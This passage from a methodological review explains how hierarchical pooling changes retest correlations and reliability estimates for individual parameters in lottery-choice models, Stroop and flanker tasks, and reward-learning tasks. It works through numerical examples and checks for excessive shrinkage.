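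They also used the first session's estimates to predict the second session's choices. The table gives the average deviance, which is −2 times the summed log probabilities of the actual choices. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 191.

| Prediction based on | Model | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's own parameters | Prospect theory | 149 | 141 |
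| The person's own parameters | TAX | 149 | 146 |
| The group's average parameters | Prospect theory | 187 | 147 |
| The group's average parameters | TAX | 209 | 151 |

(Scheibehenne and Pachur's text gives the two figures in the third row in the opposite order. This is apparently a slip, since their plot and their conclusions both favour the pooled estimates.)

On another measure, the average probability given to the actual choice, pooling barely changed predictions from a person's own parameters and made predictions from the group's average 4 to 5 percentage points worse. But as we saw with the electricity customers, overconfident forecasts can score well on this measure. Pooling gave lower values of θ, which made the forecasts less extreme. They scored slightly worse on most choices but avoided a few very large errors. I give more weight to deviance because it is a form of the log score.

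The pooled column also shows that a person's own history improved predictions only a little. Prospect theory gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 0.59 with the group's parameters and 0.60 with each person's own. This comparison may understate the value of individual estimates, because averaging deviance over the posterior distribution penalises their greater uncertainty. In a different gambling task, *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports that people's own parameters predicted their later choices significantly better than the average parameters did.

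### Smaller changes, same ranking

Pooling can reduce the absolute change in people's estimates between sessions without making any of them more accurate. Suppose we estimate a parameter for four people in two sessions, with a mean of 1 each time, and then move every estimate halfway to the mean.

| Person | Separate, session 1 | Separate, session 2 | Halved, session 1 | Halved, session 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
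| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| D | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Everyone's change between sessions falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the coefficient of variation halves. But A and B still swap places, as do C and D, and the correlation between sessions stays at 0.74. This is the equal-shrinkage result from the first section. If we moved everyone to the mean, the parameter would be perfectly stable but would no longer distinguish between people.

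More generally, if the estimates have the same standard deviation in both sessions and a correlation of r, then

standard deviation of the change = standard deviation between people × √(2(1 − r)).

The coefficient of variation divides the change between a person's two estimates by the mean, so it falls when people's estimates move closer together, even if r stays the same. For θ in TAX, the drop in r from 0.74 to 0.29 would by itself have raised the coefficient by about 65 per cent. The coefficient fell instead, so pooling must have cut the spread between people, relative to the mean, by roughly 40 per cent or more. Dividing the change by the spread between people instead of by the mean would remove this artificial gain in stability.

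### A correlation that depends on a few people

Equal shrinkage cannot explain why the correlation for θ fell. Scheibehenne and Pachur's plots suggest that the original 0.74 was partly due to a few people with very high values in both sessions. Suppose four people have estimates of (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) in the two sessions, and a fifth has (2, 2). The first four people's estimates are uncorrelated, but including the fifth raises the correlation to 0.98. If pooling changes only the fifth person's estimates, from 2 to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.44, although that person still has the highest value in both sessions.

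In this example, pooling leaves the ranking unchanged. In the experiment, rank correlations followed a similar pattern to ordinary correlations, so pooling probably changed the order of some people. This can happen when pooling shrinks some people's estimates more than others.

Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013) called this shrinkage unwarranted in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, an earlier conference paper on TAX alone. They argued that an estimate that is extreme by luck should move back towards the average a week later, whereas many of these extreme values recurred. This is good evidence that something in these people's choices is stable, but weaker evidence that it is θ, because another parameter, or something the model leaves out, could produce the same extreme value of θ twice.

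The separate estimates are not a neutral standard either, because their flat prior for θ ran from 0 to 5. When a person's choices left θ uncertain, the posterior mean could be well above the most likely value. In the first session, the separate estimates of θ in TAX had a mean of 0.58 and a median of 0.33, while the pooled group value was 0.14. By 2014, Scheibehenne and Pachur attributed the strong shrinkage to parameters that were hard to distinguish using the choice data, and no longer treated it as a flaw of hierarchical estimation.

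### Two parameters that do nearly the same job

Unlike an ordinary weight, α also changes how curved the value function is, so choices can in principle separate α from θ. In practice this can take a lot of data.

Suppose one person has α = 0.5 and θ = 0.17, another has α = 0.7 and θ = 0.10, and neither distorts probabilities. If we offer them a 90 per cent chance of €100 or a 10 per cent chance of €1,000, each chooses the first lottery 73 per cent of the time. If we offer them a 50 per cent chance of €100 or a certain €30, the first person gambles 48 per cent of the time and the second 54 per cent. We would need about 250 answers to the second question for that gap to reach two standard errors.

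A hierarchical model has to divide the differences between people among such parameters. To see what can go wrong, let a and b be the distances of one person's two parameters from their population means, and suppose that choices reveal only the sum a + b. If the population variances are A and B, and the model assumes that a and b are independent and normal, the conditional means are

estimate of a = (a + b) × A/(A + B),

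estimate of b = (a + b) × B/(A + B).

If the true variances are A = 1 and B = 1, the choices determine only that they add up to 2, so A = 1.9 and B = 0.1 fits exactly as well. Under that second division, someone with a = 1 and b = 1 gets estimates of 1.9 and 0.1. Across people, the estimates of a have a standard deviation of 1.34 and those of b have one of 0.07, although the true value is 1 for both. The model therefore exaggerates the differences in a and makes b look almost constant. Its predictions are unaffected because they depend only on the sum, which is still correct for everyone.

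Real choices usually carry some information about the split, but with 64 people that information may be so weak that the prior or a few unusual people determine the result. Scheibehenne and Pachur found a correlation of −0.92 between the group means of α and θ in the posterior distribution for prospect theory, and −0.82 for the corresponding pair in TAX, so the data were consistent with a higher outcome sensitivity if choice sensitivity was lower. When they fixed each person's θ in TAX at its earlier estimate, outcome sensitivity shrank far less. This supports the explanation, although fixing one parameter usually makes a related one easier to estimate, even if the fixed values are wrong.

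The problem extends beyond these two models. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, warn that parameters are harder to estimate and interpret when they are strongly correlated. Scheibehenne and Pachur point to simulations suggesting that such correlations should be expected whenever a model combines an adjustable utility function with a probabilistic choice rule.

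### The case for pooling

A defender of pooling can reply that it is meant to lower the average error, not to improve the correlation for every parameter. The predictions support this. Besides the lower deviance with pooling, Scheibehenne and Pachur found that the squared prediction error of separate estimates was 1.16 times that of pooled ones for TAX, and 1.1 times for prospect theory.

Their experiment was also unusually well suited to separate estimation, since few studies collect 138 choices per person. When they refitted TAX to a random tenth of each person's first-session choices, pooling raised the average probability that the model gave to the person's later choices by about 4 per cent. With the full data, pooling had made almost no difference to this probability.

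Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, report that pooling made individual risk parameters significantly more reliable. They explain that several sets of parameters often fit a person's choices almost equally well, and that pooling uses information about the population to choose among them. This is sensible for prediction, but in such cases a person's rank depends partly on an assumption about everyone else, and people with quite different parameters may be ranked nearly the same.

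Simulations can make pooling look better than it is. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, found that pooling recovered the true parameters somewhat more accurately than fitting each person separately. Scheibehenne and Pachur point out that the simulated people all had the same parameters. The simulation therefore could not show whether pooling hides real differences between people.

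### Checking for excessive shrinkage

The easiest check is to plot each person's separate and pooled estimates side by side, joined by a line, and to add the separate estimates from another session if there is one. If pooling pulls people toward the group average even though their separate estimates are extreme in both sessions, that is a warning sign. The plot cannot show which estimates are right, for the reasons given above.

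Posterior correlations show whether a trade-off could be responsible. We should check them within each person as well as for the group means. A correlation within one person's posterior means that we cannot separate the two parameters using that person's choices. A correlation across people may instead reflect a real pattern in the population, such as people who are more sensitive to outcomes choosing less consistently. Scheibehenne and Pachur suggest allowing for correlated parameters in the prior. Fixing one parameter is simpler, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure that parameter.

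The most informative check is to simulate people with known parameters and try to recover them. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, did this for a simplified version of prospect theory. They simulated 1,000 people per condition, each of whom accepted or rejected 64 gambles with an equal chance of a gain and a loss. In one condition, replacing a flat prior with the distribution from which the people were drawn raised the squared correlation between true and estimated values from 0.29 to 0.42 for outcome sensitivity and from 0.52 to 0.74 for loss aversion, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 for choice sensitivity. Even the correct population distribution, which researchers would not know in a real study, barely helped to rank people on choice sensitivity.

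However, the 95 per cent intervals in that condition contained the true values only 57 to 66 per cent of the time. If the prior matches the population, exact calculations should give 95 per cent. The computation was therefore probably inaccurate, which may explain some of the poor recovery.

For a two-session study, I would simulate at least two populations, one in which choice sensitivity varies widely and one in which it hardly varies. If both produce the pooled estimates seen in the real data, we cannot use those estimates to determine how much people differ in choice sensitivity.

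Better questions may help more than better statistics. In a simulated learning task, Spektor and Kellen found that also showing people the outcome of the option they had not chosen raised the squared correlation for choice sensitivity from 0.52 to 0.64, while doubling the number of trials raised it to 0.62. In our example with two gamblers, we could multiply the stakes of the second question by ten, offering a 50 per cent chance of €1,000 or a certain €300. The first person would then gamble 44 per cent of the time and the second 71 per cent, and about 14 answers would be enough to reach two standard errors. But Scheibehenne and Pachur's lotteries already included both small and large stakes, so varying the stakes does not always remove the trade-off.

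## The Stroop task: intraclass correlations that understate differences

In the lottery experiment, pooling information across people made no clear difference to most correlations between sessions. Researchers who use the Stroop task, a classic test of attention, have reported much larger gains from hierarchical models. The task involves no rewards or preferences, but this report includes it because these researchers have debated more fully than anyone else whether the intraclass correlation (ICC) shows how much people differ.

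In the Stroop task, people see a colour word and report the colour of its letters. The word and the colour match on congruent trials, such as "red" in red letters, and conflict on incongruent trials, such as "red" in blue letters. Nearly everyone responds more slowly on incongruent trials. A person's Stroop effect is their average response time on incongruent trials minus their average on congruent ones. Like a preference weight, it describes how strongly someone responds to a change in what they see, and we have to estimate it from a limited number of noisy responses. V can therefore stand for the variance of true effects between people, and E for the error variance of one person's estimate.

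### A dependable effect that ranks people poorly

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known tasks and repeated them about three weeks later. Just over a hundred students, in two groups, provided usable Stroop data, with 240 trials of each kind per session. The ICC for the Stroop effect, in the agreement form, was only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other. Yet the effect is among the most dependable findings in psychology, and a project in which several laboratories repeated the same experiments found it every time. In the flanker task, where people report the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows, the ICCs were 0.40 and 0.57. An impulsivity questionnaire given to the same students had higher ICCs, from 0.70 to 0.89.

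Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox. They explain that differences between people help research on individual differences but hurt experiments on average effects. Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 60 milliseconds on average, and each person's estimate has a standard error of 20 milliseconds. People's true effects have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds in the first task and 5 in the second. With fifty people, the average effect is 15 standard errors above zero in the first task and 21 in the second, so an experimenter would prefer the second, but its reliability is 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the first.

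The students' results show the same thing. In the first group, the flanker effect had a smaller measurement error than the Stroop effect (15 milliseconds against 21) but a lower ICC. If we ignore shifts between sessions, these figures imply that the standard deviation of true effects across students was about 12 milliseconds in the flanker task and 26 in the Stroop task.

Subtraction makes the problem worse. Plain response times in the Stroop task had ICCs of 0.67 to 0.77 in the first group, because some people are consistently quicker than others. Subtracting one condition from the other removes this difference, as experimenters intend, but the noise from both conditions remains.

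### Why fewer trials lower the ICC

Let σ be the standard deviation of a person's response times from trial to trial, and L the number of trials in each condition. An average over L trials has an error variance of σ²/L, and the difference between two such averages has twice that. If true effects stay the same between sessions, then

ICC = V / (V + 2σ²/L).

*Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) provides realistic values from 24 datasets from the Stroop task and similar tasks. Trial noise typically had a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds, and true effects had a standard deviation of about 25 milliseconds, so V is 625. With 100 trials per condition, E is 2 × 200²/100 = 800 and the ICC is 625/1,425 = 0.44. With 400 trials per condition, E falls to 200 and the ICC rises to 0.76, although the people and the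 task are the same.

An ICC of 0.44 correctly describes how well averages over 100 trials distinguish between people, but it understates the stability of the true effects, which do not change in this example. Recruiting more people narrows the confidence interval around the same low figure but does not correct the understatement.

Donzallaz, Boehm and colleagues (2024), in *Do modeling choices matter for the reliability of individual difference measures*, recount that Rouder and Haaf raised this problem in 2019: reliability is not "portable" between studies with different numbers of trials. A more portable measure is the task's signal-to-noise ratio, γ = √V/σ. Dividing the formula above by σ² gives

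ICC = γ² / (γ² + 2/L).

The ratio was typically about 1/8 in the 24 datasets and ranged from 0.05 to 0.37. Since γ does not contain L, researchers can use it to compare a task with 50 trials to one with 500.

Noise weakens a correlation between two such tasks more than a correlation between one task and an error-free variable, because both task measures are noisy. If each has a reliability of 0.44, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.35. Rouder and colleagues list twelve published correlations between the Stroop and flanker effects, which range from −0.05 to 0.23 and average about 0.1. Dividing that average by 0.44 gives an estimated true correlation of roughly 0.24. The calculation is crude because the studies differed in their number of trials, but it suggests that the true relationship between these two tasks is more often weak than strong.

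### Reading the correlation from a trial-level model

Rouder and Haaf, and then Haines and colleagues in 2020, proposed modelling single trials instead of averaging them first. Chen, Pine and colleagues, in *Trial and error*, set out this approach in detail. In a simple version, a person's response time on one trial is

response time = a + xθ + noise,

where x is 0 on congruent trials and 1 on incongruent ones, a is the person's usual speed on congruent trials in that session, and θ is their true effect in that session. Across people, the true effects in the two sessions have variances V₁ and V₂ and a covariance C. These numbers form the covariance matrix, which the model estimates from all the trials together. The model-derived correlation is

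ρ = C / √(V₁ × V₂).

It is the correlation between people's true effects in the two sessions, and it leaves out the estimation noise in any individual's score.

A trial-level model can estimate the correlation between people's true effects in the two sessions without measuring any one person well. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 625 in each session and a correlation of 0.9, so their covariance is about 563. With 100 trials per condition, people's average effects have a variance of 1,425. The noise is independent between sessions, so the covariance of the averages is still 563, and their correlation is 563/1,425 = 0.39. The spread of each person's trials within a session shows that noise contributed 800 to the variance. Subtracting that leaves 625, and the corrected correlation is 563/625 = 0.9. The model makes the same correction as part of the fitting.

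This also addresses the ICC's inability, noted at the start, to distinguish real change in people from estimation error. The model estimates the noise from trials within a session, so it can attribute any further disagreement between sessions to real change, but only if it describes the noise correctly.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to Hedge and colleagues' first group and to 42 people who did a flanker task twice, about seven weeks apart. The table compares the consistency ICC with the most probable value of the model-derived correlation.

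| Effect | ICC of averages | Model-derived correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stroop | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Flanker, conflicting against matching arrows | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Flanker, errors against correct responses | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The increases are large for the first two effects, but the estimates are imprecise. For the Stroop effect, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.32 to 0.99, which includes both the ICC of 0.49 and almost perfect stability.

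### How slow responses affect the answer

The figure of 0.71 also depends on the assumed distribution of response times. Of the five distributions Chen and colleagues tried, the normal fitted worst and gave 0.96. The ex-Gaussian, which adds a long tail of slow responses to a normal curve, fitted best and gave 0.71. When they fitted the normal version by a form of maximum likelihood, the estimate got stuck at exactly 1. Subtracting the trial noise from the ICC by hand gave 1.18, which is impossible for a correlation.

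They had kept every response, from 1 millisecond to almost 31 seconds. A few extremely slow responses can greatly inflate the estimate of σ, and the correction then removes more noise than the averages contain. Hedge and colleagues discarded extreme times before averaging and obtained an ICC of 0.60 from the same group. Their ICC was the agreement form, which also counts the drop in the average effect between sessions as error, so ordinary data cleaning seems to have closed at least half of the gap between 0.49 and 0.71.

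The two figures also describe slightly different effects. By the averages, incongruent trials slowed people by 81 milliseconds in the first session and 59 in the second. The ex-Gaussian model put the slowing at 36 and 27 milliseconds, presumably because it gave less weight to the slowest responses. The model may have measured a more stable aspect of performance, as well as removing noise from the original one.

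Haines and colleagues see this as a reason to use realistic models in general. Donzallaz and colleagues report that Haines's group obtained higher retest reliability from such models in several datasets, including one on delay discounting, where people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. That task measures a preference, so the method applies to more than response times in attention tasks. But with the Stroop data, an analyst who fitted only the normal model would have reported nearly perfect stability.

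### When individual estimates agree too well

The most impressive figures come from *On the Psychometric Evaluation of Cognitive Control Tasks* (Snijder, Tang and colleagues, 2022). In this study, 128 people recruited online did four tasks in three versions each, then repeated them all three weeks later. Averaged over the twelve combinations of task and version, the test-retest correlation was 0.39 for ordinary averages and 0.85 for hierarchical model estimates.

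Snijder and colleagues got this 0.85 by estimating each person's effect in both sessions and then correlating the estimates, rather than taking the correlation from the model itself. The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose V = 1 and E = 1 in each session, and the true effects correlate at 0.5. The raw estimates correlate at 0.25. If a hierarchical model covers both sessions and allows for their correlation, each person's estimate for one session also uses data from the other. The two estimates then share some of their errors and correlate at 0.69. The same model's covariance matrix gives the correct answer of 0.5.

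Snijder and colleagues describe a model with separate population distributions for the two sessions, which would rule out this kind of inflation. If so, the gain must come from something else, such as unequal shrinkage or the skewed (lognormal) distribution they assumed for response times.

Their own results cast doubt on the idea that trial noise was hiding stable differences. They also split each session's trials into random halves and correlated people's effects between the halves, correcting for the smaller number of trials. In one version of the Stroop task, reliability within a session was 0.87, so the averages contained little noise, but the ICC between sessions was only 0.33. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a correlation of 0.38 between the true effects. The same calculation gives 0.47 and 0.58 for the other two versions, but the hierarchical estimates correlated above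 0.75 in all three. The simplest reading of the averages is that people's Stroop effects really changed over three weeks.

A memory task gives an even stranger result. Its baseline version had only eight of the critical trials per person in a session, and scores from the two halves of a session were uncorrelated (−0.02). The hierarchical estimates still correlated above 0.75 between sessions, though eight trials seem too few to have measured individuals that well.

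The hierarchical estimates also did not raise correlations between different tasks. All eighteen correlations that Snijder and colleagues compared lay between −0.25 and 0.25, and they averaged about zero with either method. Noise weakens correlations but does not remove them, so if the tasks shared a strong common ability, with true correlations around 0.5, the averages should still have been about 0.2. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* suggests what people may carry from task to task instead. It describes earlier work in which general speed at gathering evidence and general caution were strongly related across tasks, while measures of handling conflict were not.

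### Correlations that remain uncertain

Rouder and colleagues found in simulations that hierarchical models could not recover correlations from typical studies, though they had hoped to show the opposite. They created 100 datasets for each of three true correlations, and each dataset simulated 200 people doing two tasks with 100 trials per condition and realistic noise. When the true correlation was 0.2, the model's estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.58, with a typical error of 0.17.

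That was no better than Spearman's 1904 correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction can produce impossible values. When the true correlation was 0.8, a tenth of the corrected values were above 1, and the highest was 1.72.

The hierarchical model's advantage was that its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true correlation in 89 per cent of the datasets. By contrast, an ordinary analysis of 200 people whose true effects correlate at 0.8 would typically find a correlation of 0.35, with an interval from about 0.22 to 0.47. A researcher would confidently conclude that the tasks have little in common. The hierarchical model's wide interval would have prevented this mistake, but it would not have given a precise estimate of the correlation.

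Rouder and colleagues then analysed real data from 180 people who had done two Stroop tasks and two flanker tasks. The model estimated a correlation of −0.41 for one pair of tasks, which would mean that people who were more distracted in one task were less distracted in the other. But the posterior distribution was so wide that it excluded only extreme correlations. Trial noise alone could account for almost all the variation between people in this pair's flanker task, so the data provided very little information about what that variation was related to.

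More trials would help, but the task would become very long. If σ is 200, measuring each person's effect with a standard error of 10 milliseconds takes about 800 trials per condition, or 1,600 in total. With a typical spread of true effects, reliability would then be 0.86. Participants get tired and bored over so many trials, and practice can also reduce the differences between them. Donzallaz and colleagues cite work by Kucina and colleagues in which people's true effects became more alike as they completed more trials.

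### When people really are similar

A low ICC can also mean that people differ very little, and Rouder and colleagues argue that this is largely the case here. Presumably nobody is truly faster when the word and the colour conflict, so true effects cannot be negative. If they average 60 milliseconds and are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation can't be much above 25 milliseconds without making some effects negative.

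A standard deviation of 25 milliseconds is a meaningful fraction of the average effect. About one person in six would have an effect above 85 milliseconds, and one in six below 35. But 25 milliseconds is small compared with the 200 milliseconds by which one person's responses vary from trial to trial. This makes the ICC low, and a better statistical model cannot increase the real differences between people.

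Reliability also depends on who takes part. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* stresses that reliability is a property of scores from a particular population, not of the task. If true effects in a more varied population had a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, 100 trials per condition would give an ICC of 0.76, the same as quadrupling the number of trials would give in the original population.

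Donzallaz and colleagues tested whether researchers can detect more of the differences that exist by using better models. They fitted five models to four Stroop datasets with between 38 and 522 people. The simplest assumed normally distributed response times, two used skewed distributions, and the last two also modelled how people gather evidence before they respond. The signal-to-noise ratio clearly improved in only one dataset, where it rose from below 1/10 to about 1/5. With that study's 48 trials per condition, this would raise reliability from about 0.2 to 0.5. In the other three datasets, the models' results overlapped. The normal model consistently fitted worst, but its ratio was not always the lowest.

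The published version, *Comparing the reliability of individual differences for various measurement models* (Donzallaz, Böhm and colleagues, 2026), reaches the same conclusion. It does not contradict the higher correlations that Haines and colleagues found, because the signal-to-noise ratio describes how clearly a task separates people within a session, while the model-derived correlation describes how well their true effects agree between sessions. A new model can change the correlation without improving the signal-to-noise ratio. Four datasets are also too few to establish when a more realistic model helps.

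Redesigning the task looks more promising. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (Kucina and colleagues, 2023) combined and refined existing tasks to increase individual differences relative to noise. Donzallaz and colleagues report that the new tasks had signal-to-noise ratios of 1/3 to 1/2. By the formula above, 100 trials per condition would give a reliability of 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.44 for a typical task.

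### Noise that differs from person to person

So far we have given everyone the same trial noise. In practice, people who respond more slowly also tend to vary more from trial to trial, as Snijder and colleagues note. Both they and Donzallaz and colleagues therefore allow each person to have a separate noise level. If σᵢ is the noise level of person i, we can calculate a person-specific ICC:

ICCᵢ = V / (V + 2σᵢ²/L).

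This is the reliability a population would have if everyone were as noisy as this person. It is also the person's shrinkage factor. The table shows it for three people with 100 trials per condition, when V is 625.

| Trial noise (milliseconds) | Error variance | Person-specific ICC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.44 |
| 400 | 3,200 | 0.16 |

In a population with equal numbers of these three types, the ordinary ICC uses the average error variance of 1,400 and comes to 0.31, which matches none of the types. The most erratic third accounts for most of that average, so the other two thirds are measured much more reliably than 0.31 would imply. Averaging the person-specific ICCs gives 0.45. This average equals the reliability measure that Arslan calculates from posterior variances, so two standard summaries of the same data can differ considerably when noise levels vary.

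Because a hierarchical model shrinks noisier estimates more, it can also change the ranking of people, which equal shrinkage cannot do. Suppose the population mean is 60 milliseconds, and the observed effects are 100 milliseconds for the steadiest of the three people and 140 for the most erratic. Their conditional means are 90 and 73 milliseconds, so their order reverses.

This correction depends on each person's noise level, which is itself an estimate. If a person happened to have a few slow responses, they may look erratic, and the model may shrink their effect too much. With enough trials to estimate the noise levels well, a researcher can use those levels to decide which people need more trials. The most erratic person needs 400 trials per condition to reach the reliability of 0.44 that the middle person reaches with 100.

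## Reward-learning tasks repeated: correlations that overstate accuracy

The electricity survey and the lotteries told people what each option offered, but in a reward-learning task people have to learn this by trial and error. Psychiatric researchers use these tasks because the way someone learns from wins and losses may help to explain depression or anxiety, and may change with treatment. To check that the estimates describe the person and not just their behavior that day, several groups have tested the same people twice. They often report the correlation between people's estimates in the two sessions, called the retest correlation. With hierarchical models, this correlation can be much higher than the accuracy of the estimates justifies.

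### Learning rates and inverse temperatures

In a bandit task, people choose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of reward, which may change over time. In a reversal task, the better of two options becomes the worse without warning. Waltmann, Schlagenhauf and Deserno (2022) used a typical reversal task in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*. One card won 10 cents 80 per cent of the time and lost 10 cents otherwise, while the other had the opposite odds. The odds swapped five times in 160 choices.

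The standard model keeps a value Q for each option. After an outcome R, it moves the value of the chosen option towards R:

new Q = old Q + α × (R − old Q).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If a win counts as 1 and an option's current value is 0.5, a win raises that value to 0.6 for someone with a learning rate of 0.2 and to 0.8 for someone with a learning rate of 0.6. The softmax rule then turns the values into choice probabilities. Researchers usually describe the randomness of choices by the inverse temperature β = 1/σ, so a higher β means more consistent choices. Some models instead multiply the rewards by a sensitivity parameter, which has much the same effect on choices.

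A low β also makes the learning rate hard to measure. Suppose both options have a value of 0.5, and then A wins. If β is 5, a person with a learning rate of 0.2 chooses A next time with probability 0.62, and a person with a learning rate of 0.6 with probability 0.82. If β is 1, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.57, and we would need about twenty times as many choices of this kind to tell the two learning rates apart.

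Unequal precision is therefore normal in these tasks. Katahira and colleagues cite an online study by Zorowitz and colleagues in which about a fifth of participants seemed to respond carelessly and had markedly lower inverse temperatures. Patients with psychiatric disorders also tend to have lower inverse temperatures, so estimates may be least precise for the people researchers most want to measure.

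### Higher figures from joint models

For *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart. One task was a four-option bandit with 200 choices, each of which could bring a win, a loss, both or neither. In the other, people chose between a sure amount and an even gamble, with the offers adjusted to each person's earlier answers. They first fitted a hierarchical model to each session and correlated the individual estimates across sessions. They then fitted both sessions in one model and took the model-derived correlation from its covariance matrix, as in the Stroop studies.

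| Parameter | Retest correlation, sessions fitted separately | Model-derived correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate for rewards | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Learning rate for punishments | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity to rewards | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Sensitivity to punishments | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Lapse (random choices) | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Loss aversion (gambles) | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Risk aversion (gambles) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
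| Inverse temperature (gambles) | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Every figure except the lapse parameter's is higher in the last column. Both columns come from hierarchical models, so shrinkage alone does not explain the difference.

The bandit results look less impressive when the estimates are used to predict choices. Using each person's own parameters from the first session, the model assigned an average probability of 0.42 to their choices in the second, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. This was not significantly better than using the group's average parameters, whereas in the gambling task it was. Mkrtchian and colleagues suspect the learning model fitted less well because some people performed at chance level.

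A larger study found a similar rise. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five online tasks, including a bandit, gambles and a choice of how much mental effort to make for points. Of these people, 115 repeated the tasks 14 days later. Average reliability across parameters was 0.426 with individual estimates and 0.635 with joint models. An earlier study of 58 people, *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks* (Pike, Tan and colleagues, 2024), found that many individual parameter estimates were less reliable than simple scores such as accuracy, and that joint models again gave higher reliability estimates.

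The reward-bias task, one of five in the 2026 study, did not follow this pattern. In this task, moving dots show which of two slot machines is switched on. People know that one machine pays out 30 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so they may favour the one that pays out more often when the dots are hard to read. Three of the model's four parameters had an estimated reliability of zero, whichever method the researchers used. Pike and colleagues call this an important rebuttal to critics of joint models, because it shows that joint modelling does not necessarily raise reliability.

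Joint models do not necessarily make every parameter stable. Katahira and colleagues also argue that the correlation from a joint model does not measure the accuracy of any individual's estimate. They show that the ordinary retest correlation can mislead too when researchers use hierarchical models.

### Unequal precision and the retest correlation

Katahira and colleagues also simulated a mix of the two kinds of people from their example in the first section. Half respond erratically, and their estimates have a standard error of 2. The other half respond steadily, with a standard error of 0.5. True parameters again have a standard deviation of 1 and stay the same in both sessions. In one simulated sample, the retest correlation was 0.413 for separate estimates and 0.657 for pooled ones.

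The error variances are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. The separate estimates therefore have an expected variance of 1 + 2.125 = 3.125 and an expected retest correlation of 1/3.125 = 0.32. The simulated sample came out somewhat higher by chance.

For the pooled estimates, the shrinkage factor λ is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for erratic people and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for steady ones. If the population mean is zero, a pooled estimate is λ × (true parameter + error). Across everyone,

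covariance between sessions = average of λ² = (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34,

variance in each session = average of λ² × (1 + E) = average of λ = 0.50,

retest correlation = 0.34/0.50 = 0.68.

The second line uses λ × (1 + E) = 1. The covariance of the pooled estimates with the true parameters is the average of λ, or 0.50. Their accuracy, measured as the squared correlation with the true parameters, is therefore 0.50²/(0.50 × 1) = 0.50.

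| | Separate estimates | Pooled estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retest correlation, erratic people only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Retest correlation, steady people only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Retest correlation, everyone | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Squared correlation with the truth, everyone | 0.32 | 0.50 |

For separate estimates, the retest correlation equals the squared correlation between the estimates and the true parameters, as expected under classical test theory. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate, raising this squared correlation from 0.32 to 0.50, but it raises the retest correlation by 0.36, twice as much.

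This happens because the model shrinks the same people strongly in both sessions. An erratic person with a true parameter of 2 gets an estimate of 0.4 on average in each session. The error is similar both times, so it raises the retest correlation without making the estimates more accurate. For any mix of people, the expected retest correlation of pooled estimates exceeds their squared correlation with the truth by the variance of λ divided by the mean of λ. The excess is zero if everyone has the same precision.

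Readers also can't tell from the overall figure how poorly the model measures half the people. If the erratic half were patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, a clinic might read the 0.68 as good reliability, although reliability among its patients would be only 0.20. Katahira and colleagues recommend assessing reliability within more uniform groups when precision seems to vary.

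They also say that the square root of reliability still shows how much estimation error weakens a correlation with an outside variable, even when precision varies. This is true of separate estimates, but it holds for pooled estimates only if reliability means the squared correlation with the truth rather than the retest correlation. Suppose the true correlation with a symptom score is 0.6 among both erratic and steady people. The pooled estimates would correlate with the score at 0.6 × √0.50 = 0.42. Someone who used the retest correlation would expect 0.6 × √0.68 = 0.49, and might conclude from the observed 0.42 that the true correlation was only 0.51.

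Katahira and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a reversal task with a mix of people with high and low inverse temperatures. When everyone had a similar inverse temperature, the estimation method had little effect on the retest correlation of the learning rate. In mixed populations, pooling raised the correlation, and raised it more when the assumed population distribution was narrower.

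### Too much shrinkage can look like better reliability

A hierarchical model may also underestimate how much people differ, for instance when two parameters trade off against each other, as in the lottery models. The retest correlation can then rise while the estimates get worse. In the example above, suppose the model assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 between people when the true value is 1. The shrinkage factors drop to 0.01 for erratic people and 0.14 for steady ones, so steady people have about fourteen times as much weight as erratic ones, up from four times. The expected retest correlation rises from 0.68 to 0.79, but the squared correlation between the estimates and the true values falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

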